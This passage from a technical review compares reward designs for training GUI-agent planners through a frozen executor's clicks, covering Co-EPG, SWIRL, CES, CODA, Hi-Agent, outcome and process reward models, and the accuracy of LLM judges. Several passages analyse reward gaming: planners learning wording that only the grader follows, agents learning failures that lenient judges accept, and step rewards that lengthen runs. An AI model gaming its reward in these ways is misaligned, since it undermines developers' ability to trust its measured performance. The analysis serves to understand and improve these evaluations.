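The web test is larger. *Why Generate a Click?* (2026), a paper on adding small decision modules to web agents, uses 1,253 test steps from new tasks, 973 from new websites and 3,820 from new domains. The average in the table weights the three groups equally, although new domains account for 63% of the steps.

Weighting by steps changes the measured gain in each round. In round 2, GRPO raised the 7B planner's score by 1.5 points on new tasks and 0.7 on new websites but lowered it from 53.0% to 52.2% on new domains. The unweighted average of these changes is a gain of 0.5 points, but counting every step equally gives a loss of about 0.1. The same weighting increases the round 1 gain from 0.9 to 1.7 points and reduces the round 3 gain from 1.9 to 1.6. Each unweighted average score has a sampling error of around 0.7 points, so the smaller gains could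 easily be luck.

GRPO led to an increase in all twelve comparisons, which is more convincing than any single increase. The comparisons aren't independent, since the planners share test steps and much of their training data, but twelve increases would still be unlikely by chance. GRPO with the panel probably produces a real gain of about one or two points.

### The two benchmarks in 2026

Zhao and colleagues claimed the best results to date on both benchmarks. They based the web claim on Co-EPG's score of 58.4%, against 57.2% for AGUVIS-7B. Their web comparison leaves out UI-TARS-7B, an end-to-end agent that they include in their phone comparison. Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *Anticipatory Planning for Multimodal AI Agents* that UI-TARS-7B scores 63.1% on Multimodal-Mind2Web, and 66.0% when GPT-4.1 plans for it. If the test conditions match, Co-EPG was several points behind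 an existing model when it came out. On the high-level setting of AndroidControl, the best score that Liang and colleagues report is 75.3%, against 74.2% for Co-EPG.

But test conditions often differ. OS-Atlas-7B, another end-to-end agent, scores 71.2% on high-level AndroidControl in Zhao and colleagues' table. *GUI-JEPA* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) reports 56.5% for the same model, and Liang and colleagues report 29.8%. The gap of about 40 points between the highest and lowest scores is much larger than any gain from GRPO.

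Papers differ in which steps they test and in what they accept as a correct action. Wang and colleagues use the full AndroidControl test set of 8,444 steps, while *GoClick* (2026), a paper on a small grounding model, uses a random 500, as does Co-EPG. Fan and colleagues follow GUI-R1 in accepting any point within 14% of the screen from the recorded one. Co-EPG's phone test instead finds the smallest visible element around the click. On Multimodal-Mind2Web, *Why Generate a Click?* cuts each page down to a window that contains the right element and offers up to 64 candidates. These differences mostly don't affect comparisons within one paper, such as those between SFT and GRPO.

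The recorded answers also contain errors. Leung, Xi and Zuo (2025), in *AndroidControl-Curated*, judged about 30% of AndroidControl to be ambiguous or wrongly labelled. After their corrections, the score of Qwen3-VL-235B, a far larger model than Co-EPG's planners, rose by about 15 points to 76.5%. This increase probably overstates the effect of the label errors. They looked for faulty labels among tasks that three agents had all failed, so corrections could only raise those agents' scores. They also replaced a strict rule about the exact click point with a target box, which Co-EPG's test effectively had already.

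Still, if the training recordings contain similar errors, Co-EPG's reward inherits them.

Researchers still use both benchmarks. Fan and colleagues report results on them and on AndroidWorld, a set of 116 tasks that agents carry out in a running Android emulator. *Mem-W* (2026), a paper on memory for GUI agents, uses a second version of AndroidControl. But live tests have become more persuasive, partly because step-by-step matching doesn't measure an agent's ability to recover from mistakes, as *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) points out.

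Online-Mind2Web tests agents on live websites. According to *From Off-Policy to On-Policy* (2026), it has 300 tasks on 136 real sites, and a language model judges whether the agent succeeded. *A Survey on Foundations and Frontiers of Multimodal Agentic Frameworks* (2026) reports a score of 88.2% on it for UI-TARS-2, a later version of UI-TARS.

Zhao and colleagues report no live results. Their only other test is on OmniACT, a collection of desktop and web screens, where Co-EPG scored 53.2 after two rounds and GPT-4o with UGround scored 34.0. Co-EPG had trained on OmniACT's training set, which presumably explains much of that lead. Yang and colleagues found that scores on recorded steps predict live success poorly during reinforcement learning, particularly without a KL penalty. Co-EPG uses a small KL penalty, but it is still unclear whether its extra point or two per round would help it complete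 tasks on real websites.

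## Systems that reward a planner for what its executor does

Co-EPG's grounding model returns only a point, so the planner itself has to choose the action type and the text. In other systems, the planner writes a single instruction, such as "enter 50 in the MILES FROM LOCATION field", and an executor produces the whole action. The planner's reward then depends on everything the executor does with that instruction.

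Four systems from 2025 reward a planner for what its executor does. *SWIRL* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) divides a phone agent into a Navigator that plans and an Interactor that acts, and trains the two in turn. *Hi-Agent* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) also trains both models of a phone agent, but adds a judge's assessment to the planner's reward. The other two systems keep the executor fixed. *CODA* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) is an agent for scientific software. CES (Deng and colleagues) is a phone agent in which a third model records progress for the planner.

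### What the executor sees besides the plan

In SWIRL, CES and Hi-Agent, the executor gets the planner's instruction and the current screenshot but not the user's request, so the instruction has to identify the next step.

CODA's executor gets much more input. It is UI-TARS-1.5, a 7-billion-parameter agent that can also operate software by itself, and it receives the previous screenshot and all earlier plans and actions along with the new plan. This makes the reward a less strict test of the plan. Suppose an earlier plan mentioned that the search radius comes after the price, and the planner now writes only "continue with the form". An executor that has read the history may still click the radius field, and the vague plan then gets full reward. Part of that reward is for planning that the executor did, which is fine as long as the planner always works with this executor. UI-TARS-1.5 probably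 can't make up for many bad plans in CODA's tests, because it completed only about 5% of the tasks by itself.

### Credit for a partly correct action

SWIRL and CES use the same formula and the same weights:

reward = 0.1 × format + 0.9 × (0.2 × type + 0.8 × parameters)

In CES, each term is 1 or 0, and the parameters are the click position, the text or the scroll direction. A click in the wrong box therefore gets 0.28, whereas Co-EPG would give it 0.

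This partial credit gives a weak planner something to learn from, but GRPO can magnify it. Suppose the recorded action is a click on the radius field, and all four of the coordinator's instructions are wrong. Three lead to clicks elsewhere and one leads to a scroll, so the rewards are 0.28, 0.28, 0.28 and 0.10. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, each wrong click has an advantage of +0.58 and the scroll has −1.73. Three correct clicks and one wrong click would produce the same advantages, so GRPO pushes the planner towards the wrong clicks as strongly as it would towards correct ones.

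CODA gives a reward of 1 for the right action type and up to 1 more for closeness to the reference action, for instance the distance between two clicks. A grounding model that clicks just outside the target is nearly right, but a planner that picks the neighbouring element has made the wrong decision. If "Save" is correct and "Delete" sits beside it, a plan to click "Delete" would still get almost full reward. The correct plan would score higher, if the group of sampled plans contains one.

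Hi-Agent's planner reward is a weighted sum of three scores:

- whether the output has the required format
- whether the executor's action has the same type as the reference action and lands within a set distance of it
- how highly a frozen 72-billion-parameter vision-language model rates the plan

Wu and colleagues call the sum a "foresight" reward. Only the judge's score accounts for anything beyond the current step, and it is a prediction of whether the plan will help, because nobody carries out the later steps. The score gives a sensible plan some credit even if the executor misclicks, but it can also credit a plan that only sounds sensible.

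### Training the planner and the executor in turn

Both of SWIRL's models start as the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL. A warm-up on 1,500 recorded phone steps teaches each its job separately, the Navigator by SFT and the Interactor by GRPO. Then Lu and colleagues run 20 rounds on 2,000 further steps. Each round has two halves:

1. They freeze the Interactor and train the Navigator. The Navigator writes eight instructions per step, the Interactor acts on each one, and the score for the action becomes the Navigator's reward.
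2. They freeze the Navigator and train the Interactor. The Navigator writes one set of instructions, and the Interactor learns to turn them into the recorded actions.

While the Navigator trains, the frozen Interactor runs on separate hardware, and the training program calls it over the network like any other reward function. This setup keeps only one model in training memory at a time, but it uses half of the 16 GPUs just to serve the Interactor.

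Lu and colleagues also prove a theorem about this kind of alternation. Let J be the expected total reward of the two models together. Each update changes one model, keeps the other fixed, and chooses the new version that maximises

F = L − C × D

L is the expected gain from the new version's choices, judged by how good those choices were for the old pair. D is the largest KL divergence between the old and new versions on any screen. The constant C is 4γε/(1 − γ)², where γ is the weight on future rewards and ε is the largest possible advantage. The proof has three steps:

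1. An earlier result on multi-agent learning shows that each update raises J by at least F.
2. Leaving the model unchanged gives F = 0, because L and D are then both zero. The best available F is therefore never negative.
3. So J never falls from one update to the next, or from one round to the next. If rewards are bounded, J has a ceiling and must converge.

For the training SWIRL actually does, this guarantee is nearly a truism. Lu and colleagues note that γ = 0 suits recorded data, in which each step stands alone. C is then also 0, J is the average reward for a single action, and L is exactly the change in J. The theorem reduces to the statement that if an update raises the average reward while the partner stays fixed, the average reward goes up. The result has more content for live tasks, where changing one model also changes which screens the pair will meet later. But the further assumption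 that the two models choose independently given the screen is a problem there, because SWIRL's Interactor reads the Navigator's instruction before it acts.

The theorem also assumes that expectations are exact and that every update finds a version with F of at least zero. Lu and colleagues instead estimate advantages from five or eight samples and replace the exact penalty with GRPO's clipping and a KL term. They also drop steps whose average reward is too low or already perfect, so the set of steps changes during training. In practice, a training round can therefore lower J. Even under the theorem's assumptions, J can settle far below the best possible value.

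In SWIRL, J is the reward the program computes for correct format and agreement with recorded actions. Copying an annotator's mistake, such as a click on the wrong button, therefore raises J. A planner also lowers J if it sets the price before the radius when the annotator did the reverse, even though the user would be just as happy with either order. Because the proof assumes nothing about what the user wants, it would also hold for a reward that favoured harmful clicks.

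### SWIRL's results

Lu and colleagues tested SWIRL on the high-level setting of AndroidControl and on GUI-Odyssey, a set of recorded phone tasks that run across several apps. They used no training data from either. SWIRL got 51.2% of steps right on AndroidControl and 51.7% on GUI-Odyssey. The 7-billion-parameter version of GUI-R1, a single model, scored 51.7% and 38.8%, so SWIRL did better only on GUI-Odyssey.

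In their ablations, Lu and colleagues mostly report an overall score, which averages accuracy on action type, click position and whole steps over the two benchmarks. After the warm-up, the pair scored 60.0. Training the models separately, as before, on the extra 2,000 steps raised this to 61.7, while alternating between them on the same data instead raised it to 63.7.

Lu and colleagues also tried to measure the Navigator's improvement separately from the Interactor's. With the fully trained Interactor, the trained Navigator scored 63.7, and a Navigator that had only been through the warm-up scored 56.3. They take the 7.4-point difference as evidence that the trained Navigator writes more detailed and accurate instructions. But the warm-up Navigator had scored 60.0 with its original Interactor. If both tests used the same warm-up Navigator, as seems likely, switching to a better-trained Interactor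 lowered the score by 3.7 points. On AndroidControl, the share of correct steps fell from 46.8% to 39.9%, although it hardly changed on GUI-Odyssey.

The Interactor had probably adapted to the way the trained Navigator writes, in which case about half of the 7.4 points would reflect a mismatch between the old Navigator and the new Interactor. This is a problem for using the executor's success to measure plan quality, because the same planner's score depends on which planner the executor trained with.

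In another ablation, with total training held constant, two long rounds of alternation scored 62.2, five rounds 62.5 and ten short rounds 63.0. Switching more often seems better, but the differences are small and reported without error estimates. Lu and colleagues also trained both models at the same time, each against the other's previous version, and this did at least as well as strict alternation. The theorem covers only updates to one model at a time, so its guarantee can't be the main reason that SWIRL works.

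The filter on training steps appears to matter more. Without it, performance was clearly worse and tended to decline. The filter removes steps where every attempt succeeds or nearly every attempt fails. Such failures can happen because the recording is wrong or because the frozen partner keeps making the same mistake. The filter dropped about four times as many steps from the Interactor's training as from the Navigator's.

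The same approach works outside GUIs. Lu and colleagues trained a "Teacher" to outline the solution to a mathematics problem and a "Student" to write the answer from that outline, with a reward of 1 if the final answer was correct. On the 500 problems in MATH500, the pair's accuracy rose from 47.2% to 64.6%, compared with 49.8% for an earlier method of training two models together from the same starting model. Nobody had to grade the outlines, but it is unclear how much of the gain came from better outlines and how much from a better Student.

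### Rewarding a model two steps from the click

CES uses an executor's actions to train its state tracker, a 4-billion-parameter language model that never sees the screen. At each step, the tracker reads the user's request, its own previous summary and the executor's latest output, and writes a new summary of progress. The coordinator reads the summary, the request and the screenshot, and writes the next instruction. The executor is the 7-billion-parameter GUI-R1, which stays frozen throughout.

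Deng and colleagues added the state tracker because a screenshot often doesn't show how much of a task is done. They gave three GUI agents pairs of screenshots from the same task and asked which came first. The agents were usually right about adjacent steps, but their accuracy dropped sharply as the steps got further apart. One reason is that the same screens, such as the phone's home screen, recur in long tasks.

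After a short stage of SFT, training has two stages, both on 3,000 steps from GUI-Odyssey:

1. The coordinator writes four instructions for each step, and the executor's actions determine their rewards. The coordinator gets its summary of progress from the annotated data, so the mistakes of an untrained tracker don't interfere.
2. Deng and colleagues freeze the coordinator, and the state tracker writes four summaries. Each summary goes to the coordinator, the resulting instruction goes to the executor, and the reward for the executor's action goes back to the tracker.

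Suppose the agent has already set the price, but the page now hides the price box in a closed menu. A summary that leaves this out may lead the coordinator to set the price again. The executor then clicks the wrong thing, and the summary gets a low reward.

The longer chain makes the reward noisier. A good summary gets a low reward if the coordinator misreads it or the executor misclicks, and a poor one gets a high reward if the coordinator can see what to do from the screenshot. The reward also covers only the next action. In one example from the paper, the agent copies a meeting link in Zoom at step 9 and sends it through another app at step 18. A summary written at step 10 gets no extra reward for mentioning the link unless the link affects the next click. The tracker still carried this information across the apps, probably because it learned to do so from the annotated summaries during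 SFT.

The table shows the share of correct steps, in per cent, on GUI-Odyssey and on AMEX, another set of long recorded phone tasks.

| System | AMEX | GUI-Odyssey |
|---|---|---|
| GUI-R1-7B alone | 43.69 | 38.79 |
| CES after SFT only | 36.54 | 42.89 |
| CES after SFT and reinforcement learning | 48.48 | 53.69 |

Reinforcement learning added 11.9 points on AMEX and 10.8 on GUI-Odyssey. On AMEX, the split agent did worse than its own executor before reinforcement learning and better afterward. The executor is identical in all three rows, but its click accuracy on GUI-Odyssey still rose from 51.3% after SFT to 63.8% after reinforcement learning, so the improvement must come from the instructions it received.

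These gains aren't due to the reward alone. SFT made one pass over its data, while reinforcement learning made ten for the coordinator and five for the tracker. The steps used for reinforcement learning also came from GUI-Odyssey, which may be why CES beats its executor alone by 14.9 points there and by only 4.8 on AMEX. CES's two-point lead over SWIRL on GUI-Odyssey means little, because SWIRL had not trained on that dataset.

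Deng and colleagues also compared why GUI-R1 alone and CES failed. With CES, errors from losing track of the task fell from 14% to 2%, and planning errors fell from 12% to 4%. The errors they attribute to the executor, such as misreading the screen, stayed about the same. In one such case, the coordinator correctly wrote "Open the messaging section". The executor's reasoning described a speech bubble with a smiling face at the bottom of the screen, but the executor clicked a different bubble in the middle.

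This pattern is encouraging because most of the improvement seems to come from choosing better steps. If the coordinator had mainly learned wording that suits one executor, that executor's errors should have fallen too. The trained coordinator and tracker also helped other executors. However, training the planner did little to work around the executor's weaknesses, which now cause most of the failures.

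SWIRL and CES both compare their trained planners with GPT-5, then a new OpenAI model. When GPT-5 planned for SWIRL's Interactor, the pair got 49.5% of steps right on AndroidControl and 44.2% on GUI-Odyssey, compared with 51.2% and 51.7% when the trained Navigator planned. In CES, GPT-5 replaced both the coordinator and the tracker and scored 35.8% on AMEX and 42.5% on GUI-Odyssey, well below the trained models. GPT-5 is surely the better general planner, but its only information about what these executors needed came from a prompt. Training on an executor's actions and on recordings of relevant tasks can apparently make up for much of a small planner's disadvantage.

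### Reference actions from models

SWIRL and CES take their reference actions from recordings of people. Scientific software has few such recordings, so CODA produces its own. A language model writes new tasks based on a few human examples, and the agent attempts them repeatedly. A judge built from vision-language models then looks at the screenshots from each run and reports whether the task succeeded, whether any steps were redundant, and where the first error occurred. If the run succeeded without errors or redundant steps, every action in it becomes a reference action. (About 30% of the runs that the judge approved in a test on this software had actually failed.)

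GRPO then trains the planner against these reference actions, so the agent learns from its own successes. Tasks the agent never completes provide no reference actions, unless the judge wrongly approves a failed run.

Sun and colleagues first train four planners, one each for software used in algebra, biochemistry, mapping and astronomy. They then use SFT to train a single new planner on 770 judge-approved runs by the four specialists. They did this because reinforcement learning on all four programs at once had worked less well.

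The tests used tasks from ScienceBoard, a benchmark of scientific work done in live software. The agent succeeds if the software ends up in the right state, whichever valid steps it took to get there. The table gives the average success rate over eight tries at each task and the share of tasks the agent completed at least once in those eight tries, both as percentages.

| Agent | Average of eight tries | At least one success in eight |
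|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the executor alone | 5.14 | 15.36 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the untrained planner | 7.57 | 19.49 |
| CODA after reinforcement learning | 14.39 | 32.12 |
| CODA after the second stage | 21.04 | 39.96 |

Reinforcement learning nearly doubled the average success rate. It also increased the share of tasks completed at least once, so the planners did more than become reliable at tasks they could already sometimes complete. Almost half of the gain in the average came from biochemistry, where success rose from 13.8% to 26.3%. In algebra it rose only from 10.5% to 13.7%.

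It is unclear whether the 7.57% baseline includes the executor. Sun and colleagues label that row of the table with the planner's name alone, but elsewhere they describe their baseline as the planner and executor together. If the planner did its own clicking in that test, part of the increase to 14.39% comes from adding UI-TARS-1.5, which clicks more precisely. The second stage, which accounts for another 6.7 points, used imitation and no executor reward. A planner trained to imitate only the untrained planner's successful runs would help show what reinforcement learning contributed, but the main results don't include one.

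Hi-Agent's reference actions also come from models. Wu and colleagues had a 72-billion-parameter planner and a 7-billion-parameter executor carry out tasks together on Android emulators. After manual checking, they had about 1,200 examples, which they used to train two 3-billion-parameter models in alternation. The human check makes the references more trustworthy than CODA's but harder to produce in bulk.

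Wu and colleagues tested Hi-Agent on live tasks from Android in the Wild, a large phone benchmark. On its 96 general tasks, a single untrained 3-billion-parameter model succeeded 1.6% of the time. Splitting the work between two untrained copies raised the success rate to 60.0%. Supervised fine-tuning raised it to 67.6%, and reinforcement learning on the same data raised it to 87.9%. When they changed the starting screen so that the apps appeared in different places, Hi-Agent's success rate fell only to 83.2%. The success rate of an earlier agent, which had learned to choose clicks directly from the screen, fell from 71.9% to 27.6%.

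With 96 tasks, the 20-point gap between SFT and reinforcement learning is too large to be luck. But more than 70% of the general tasks involve searching for something, so the benchmark is narrow. On the shopping tasks, Hi-Agent scored 68.8% and the earlier agent 67.2%, which is no clear difference. Reinforcement learning also trained the executor, and the main ablation doesn't remove the judge's score from the planner's reward, so it's hard to tell how much the executor's feedback to the planner contributed.

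Wu and colleagues also report 56.5% on AndroidWorld, but that agent paired a trained executor with an untrained 72-billion-parameter planner, so its score is not evidence about the planner reward. When they trained both models, the 3-billion-parameter pair scored 26.3% and the 7-billion-parameter pair 31.9%.

### Successors in 2026

Longer training procedures now use the same kind of reward in one of their stages. Liang and colleagues first train a model to predict several steps ahead and reward it for matching a whole recorded sequence. In a second stage, a frozen executor or software tool carries out only the first predicted step, and the reward comes from comparing the click's coordinates or the tool's answer with the recorded ones. The first stage addresses a weakness of the other systems, which reward one step at a time, and the second makes sure the model's next step can be carried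 out.

Duan, Gatmiry and colleagues at Apple (2026) use no reference actions in *Online Dense Reinforcement Learning with Planning-Grounding Agent for UI Navigation*. They train an 8-billion-parameter planner on live iPhone apps, with up to 512 virtual devices running at once. A frozen grounding model, the executor, turns each plan into an action, and the device carries it out. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash then compares the screens before and after the action and judges whether the step made progress. Another judgement at the end covers the whole task.

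On the car-search page, this planner could fill in the price before the radius and get full reward for both. It also practises on screens that its own mistakes lead to, which rarely appear in recordings. The judge also evaluates the planner's reasoning, and it fails a step that makes progress by accident after reasoning that misdescribes the screen. Co-EPG's reward does not take reasoning into account. The drawback of using a judge is that a language model's judgment replaces the check against a target box. Rewarding every step also encouraged the agent to make its runs longer, and Duan and colleagues had to change how they discount the rewards to prevent this.

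Duan and colleagues report that the trained planner succeeded on AndroidWorld nearly seven times as often as the same model after SFT, although it had practised only on iPhones. On UINavBench, a benchmark of real iPhone apps, it tied with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their agent, which was rewarded at each step, also did better than one rewarded only at the end of the task, so live practice alone can't explain the large gains.

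Some similar systems reward the text of a plan without running it through an executor. A reward is of this kind if it stays the same when the plan is fixed but the executor's actions change. In *LiteGUI* (2026), for example, a vision-language judge reads the plan and the screenshots, then rates the plan on relevance, reference to elements on the screen, level of detail and correct tracking of finished subtasks. The score doesn't depend on executing the plan, so a description that sounds clear but leads to the wrong click can still score well.

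In *PACT* (2026), by contrast, the reward depends on the action, but the same model writes both the plan and the action. When a bad click follows a correct plan, ordinary GRPO makes both less likely, so training changes how the model clicks as well as how it plans. With a frozen executor, a bad click still lowers the plan's reward, but training changes only the planner.

The table compares the systems whose planner reward does depend on a separate model's action, starting with Co-EPG.

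| System | What the grader gets besides the plan | Is the grader frozen? | Source of the reference action | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-EPG, by Zhao and colleagues | Screenshot | During planner training; retrained each round | Recordings of people | Recorded web and phone steps |
| SWIRL, by Lu and colleagues | Screenshot | During planner training; trained in alternation | Recordings of people | Recorded phone steps |
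| CES, by Deng and colleagues | Screenshot | Always | Recordings of people | Recorded phone steps |
| CODA, by Sun and colleagues | Two screenshots, earlier plans and actions | Always | Agent runs that a judge approved | Live tasks in scientific software |
| Hi-Agent, by Wu and colleagues | Screenshot | During planner training; trained in alternation | Runs by larger models, checked by people | Live phone tasks |
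| iPhone agent, by Duan and colleagues | Screenshot | Always | None; a judge compares the screens before and after | Live phone tasks |

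## How this reward differs from outcome reward models and LLM judges

All of these systems use a trained model to work out the planner's reward. In Co-EPG, SWIRL and CES, that model is a grounding model, which has only learned to find things on a screen, and a fixed rule then decides whether the plan earns a reward. Calling it a reward model would be misleading, because that term usually means a model that has learned to judge outputs.

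### What each grader has learned

An outcome reward model is a trained model that predicts whether an output leads to the right result. The best-known early example comes from mathematics. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI had a language model write many solutions to each problem, and labelled each solution by whether its final answer was correct. They then trained a second model to predict that label:

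score = V(problem, solution)

V estimates the probability that a solution is correct. Its standard of correctness is stored in its weights, so it can rank solutions to new problems without an answer key.

A label on the final answer doesn't identify which steps were good, and a solution can reach the right number through bad reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato et al., DeepMind, 2022) compared final-answer labels with labels on each step. Researchers call a model that learns from step labels a process reward model.

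An LLM judge needs no training on verdicts. A general-purpose model reads the output and judges it using a prompt that explains what counts as success. Some developers also tune their judges on labelled verdicts, and a judge tuned this way differs from a reward model mainly in that it answers in words. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an influential study of the method for chatbots, found that judges tend to favour longer answers and that the order of two answers can change which one wins.

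A grounding model is trained on descriptions paired with coordinates, without labels for whether a step is worth taking. Co-EPG uses the recorded target box to determine whether it is.

Correcting the reference recording changes this reward without any retraining. Suppose the recording of the car-search page is wrong, and the agent should have filled in the price before the radius. Once someone corrects the recording, a plan for the radius field gets 0 instead of 1. An outcome reward model doesn't take a reference as input, so its score would stay the same until someone relabelled its training data and retrained it. Someone could rewrite an LLM judge's prompt, but the judge might not follow it.

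An outcome reward model can, however, grade a plan on a screen with no reference action, which the grounding reward can't do.

An LLM judge may also accept a bad argument, such as "click the price box, because the user cares most about price". The grounding model is not given the user's request and only locates the price box.

For a single plan, this reward is an outcome reward, since it scores the click and ignores the reasoning. Over a whole task it works more like a process reward, because every step gets its own score. In papers on GUI agents, "outcome reward" usually means a reward for the outcome of the whole task.

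Some systems mix these types. Hi-Agent's reward is partly a learned verdict because it includes a judge's rating. CODA uses a learned verdict one stage earlier, to choose the reference actions. CapRL, the captioning system, belongs with Co-EPG because its score comes from an answer key.

### Outcome and progress rewards for GUI agents

Researchers used outcome reward models for GUI agents before they used grounding rewards. WebRL, a 2024 system for training web agents, used a small outcome reward model to decide whether a run had succeeded. *PROGRM* (2025) argues that a single verdict treats every step of a failed run as a failure. If an agent searching for a car sets the make, price and radius correctly but then misreads the results, the correct steps get the same low reward as the mistake.

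The alternative in *PROGRM* is a model that estimates what share of the task is complete. The reward for a step is the rise in that estimate:

reward = progress now − progress k steps ago

In the main experiments, k is 1. To train the model without human labels, a program groups similar successful runs of the same task and extracts the longest sequence of actions they share, which serves as a recipe. If the recipe has five steps and a run has just completed the third, the label is 0.6. Steps outside the recipe keep the label of the step before them, so pointless scrolling doesn't raise the label. A second version takes its labels from milestones that the test environment reports.

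The experiments used 150 test tasks in the WikiHow app. After supervised fine-tuning, the agent completed 56.0% of them. Reinforcement learning raised this to 58.7% with an outcome reward model, 59.3% with progress labels from recipes and 62.0% with labels from the environment. Each score has a standard error of about four points, so these differences are weak evidence that any one method is better than another.

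The reward models differed much more. The outcome reward model classified 53% of failed runs as successes, compared with 18% and 4% for the two progress models. But each model was apparently tested on runs by the agent trained with it, since the share of genuine successes in each test equals that agent's success rate. An agent trained with a lenient model may have learned to fail in ways that the model classifies as success, so the three error rates might be closer on a shared set of runs.

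*GUI-Shepherd* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2025) trained a process reward model on 52,000 single steps. People labelled each step as right or wrong because GPT-4o's labels were less reliable, and GPT-4o wrote only the explanations. On AndroidWorld's 116 tasks, the agent succeeded 32.8% of the time before reinforcement learning, 37.0% after training with an outcome reward model and 40.5% with the process reward model. The last two results differ by only four tasks.

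Another comparison is less favourable to step rewards. In *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents*, Zheng, Mo and colleagues (2026) trained models of two sizes with a process reward and with an outcome reward. On AndroidWorld, the 3-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher with the process reward (27.5% against 26.7%), but the 7-billion-parameter model scored lower with it (36.2% against 39.7%). Dense feedback is useful only if the model that supplies it is accurate enough, and wrong verdicts at every step may be worse than a single correct verdict at the end.

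### Is the reward verifiable?

Language model researchers call a reward verifiable if a program can compute it by checking the output against something known, such as the answer to a math problem or a set of software tests.

One can argue that the grounding reward is nearly verifiable. Anyone can rerun its final check, which depends on a recorded action rather than an opinion. The learned part, the grounding model, performs a narrow task, and developers can measure its accuracy on labelled screenshots. A program that grades mathematics also has to extract the final answer from free text, and it sometimes extracts the wrong thing. On this view, the grounding model is a similar extractor that is more prone to error.

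Rewarding a plan that clearly describes the wrong element is a serious error, and the target box also makes it unlikely. The grounding model would have to misread the plan and click the right element by accident. If it misread 10% of such plans and clicked at random among the 49 other candidates on the page, about 0.2% of them would earn a reward. The true rate must be higher because real misclicks favour neighbouring and similar-looking elements, but an LLM judge has no comparable safeguard.

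The argument for calling this reward one more learned proxy is that reinforcement learning optimizes the planner against the grounding model and the fixed rule together. The planner gets a reward for any wording that moves the click into the box, including wording that no person could follow. Adding a fixed rule such as "accept any score above 0.5" to an outcome reward model doesn't make its verdict verifiable, because the model's score has to be trustworthy too. Developers can check a grounding model on descriptions that other people or models wrote, but a planner in training may produce quite different ones.

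Zheng, Mo and colleagues use "verifiable" in a broad sense to describe their milestone system, ADMIRE. A language model reads a successful run and writes a list of milestones, such as "Search button clicked". At each step, a trained text encoder turns a description of the agent's action and the next milestone into vectors and measures their similarity. If the similarity passes a threshold, it becomes the step's reward. The threshold is a fixed rule, but the reward still depends on one model to write the milestones and another to compare them with the agent's actions. ADMIRE also compares two sentences, a method that works badly for plans. The encoder would probably give "sort by lowest price" and "sort by highest price" a high similarity score.

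With ADMIRE, the same two models still reached 31.0% and 44.0% on AndroidWorld, each about four points higher than with the plain outcome reward, so a reward can be useful without being strictly verifiable. The total reward includes whether the task succeeded, and the weight on milestones shrinks during training, which probably limits the harm from bad matches.

The label "nearly verifiable" seems fair for Co-EPG's reward on ordinary web pages, where people recorded the targets and a good grounding model seldom misses a clearly described element. It is much less fair for professional software, where GTA1's grounding model found only about half of the targets on ScreenSpot-Pro. It is wrong for CODA's reward, because a judge decides which actions count as correct.

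### How accurate judges of agent runs are

A judge's precision is the share of the runs it accepts that really succeeded. If developers train an agent on those accepted runs, precision measures how clean their data is. Recall is the share of successful runs that the judge accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of failed runs that it accepts.

Precision depends on the agent as well as the judge. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of successes and 20% of failures. If the agent succeeds half the time, 80% of the accepted runs are real successes. If it succeeds one time in ten, only 31% are, because there are many more failures to accept by mistake. A judge is therefore least useful for weak agents on hard tasks, and these are often the agents developers most want to train.

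AgentRewardBench, a 2025 benchmark, was an early systematic test of LLM judges. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma et al., 2026) reports that the benchmark contains 1,302 web-agent runs with expert labels, and that no LLM judge in the original study exceeded 70% precision. The experts agreed with one another 89.3% of the time, so ambiguous tasks can't explain most of the errors. Some developers of grounding models avoid learned rewards, citing unreliable judges, and instead score each click by its distance from the edge of the labelled box.

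Sun and colleagues soon passed that 70% mark with the judge they built for CODA. They tested it on AgentRewardBench and on 377 labelled runs in the scientific software of ScienceBoard. The table gives precision and recall in per cent.

| Judge | AgentRewardBench: precision | AgentRewardBench: recall | ScienceBoard: precision | ScienceBoard: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, asked once | 64.5 | 83.4 | 41.5 | 80.1 |
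| After fine-tuning on 4,700 judgements | 73.5 | 79.0 | 43.7 | 80.1 |
| With four votes | 76.1 | 79.5 | 58.6 | 75.3 |
| With votes at several image resolutions | 78.9 | 77.4 | 65.7 | 77.9 |
| With a second model in the vote | 81.2 | 76.8 | 69.5 | 74.2 |

The system accepts a run only if all four votes are in favor. For every 100 successful runs on ScienceBoard, the single judge accepted 80, along with about 113 failed runs. The final version accepted 74 successful runs and about 33 failed ones. It removed roughly 70% of the false accepts and lost 7% of the true ones, which is a good trade when an agent can attempt more tasks.

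The gain from voting also suggests that many of the single judge's false accepts did not recur when it was given the same question again. More votes won't remove an error that the judge makes every time. In Sun and colleagues' figures, precision rose after fine-tuning while recall fell or stayed flat, although they credit fine-tuning mainly with better recall. On ScienceBoard, fine-tuning alone hardly helped.

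Rosset and colleagues at Microsoft and Browserbase changed how the judge works instead of adding votes. Their Universal Verifier first writes a list of success criteria from the task alone. They found that a model that writes the criteria and scores the run in one step tends to fit the criteria to whatever the agent did. The verifier then selects the most relevant screenshots for each criterion, so it is less likely to miss a brief error message in the middle of a long run. A separate pass looks for harmful actions the user didn't ask for, such as adding a warranty.

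It also gives two scores, one for how well the agent acted and one for whether the user got what they wanted. An agent that finds the right product but then hits a login wall gets full marks on the first score and fails on the second.

The Universal Verifier accepted 1% to 8% of failed runs, while two earlier systems, WebJudge and WebVoyager's judge, accepted at least 22% and at least 45%, respectively. It agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. But Rosset and colleagues spent three weeks improving the design by repeatedly scoring it against human labels, so it may do somewhat worse on unfamiliar tasks.

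The broadest recent test, *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), had less encouraging results. The team, which partly overlaps with CODA's, collected 1,019 runs on websites, phones, Windows and Ubuntu. Three people labelled each run, and two senior reviewers settled any disagreement. The strongest of the 27 judges tested looked adequate on the full set, but on 284 hard runs the best judge scored below 70% and the average was 52%. The human annotators had disagreed on most of these hard runs, so some of the errors reflect real ambiguity. Judges built on newer models may also do better.

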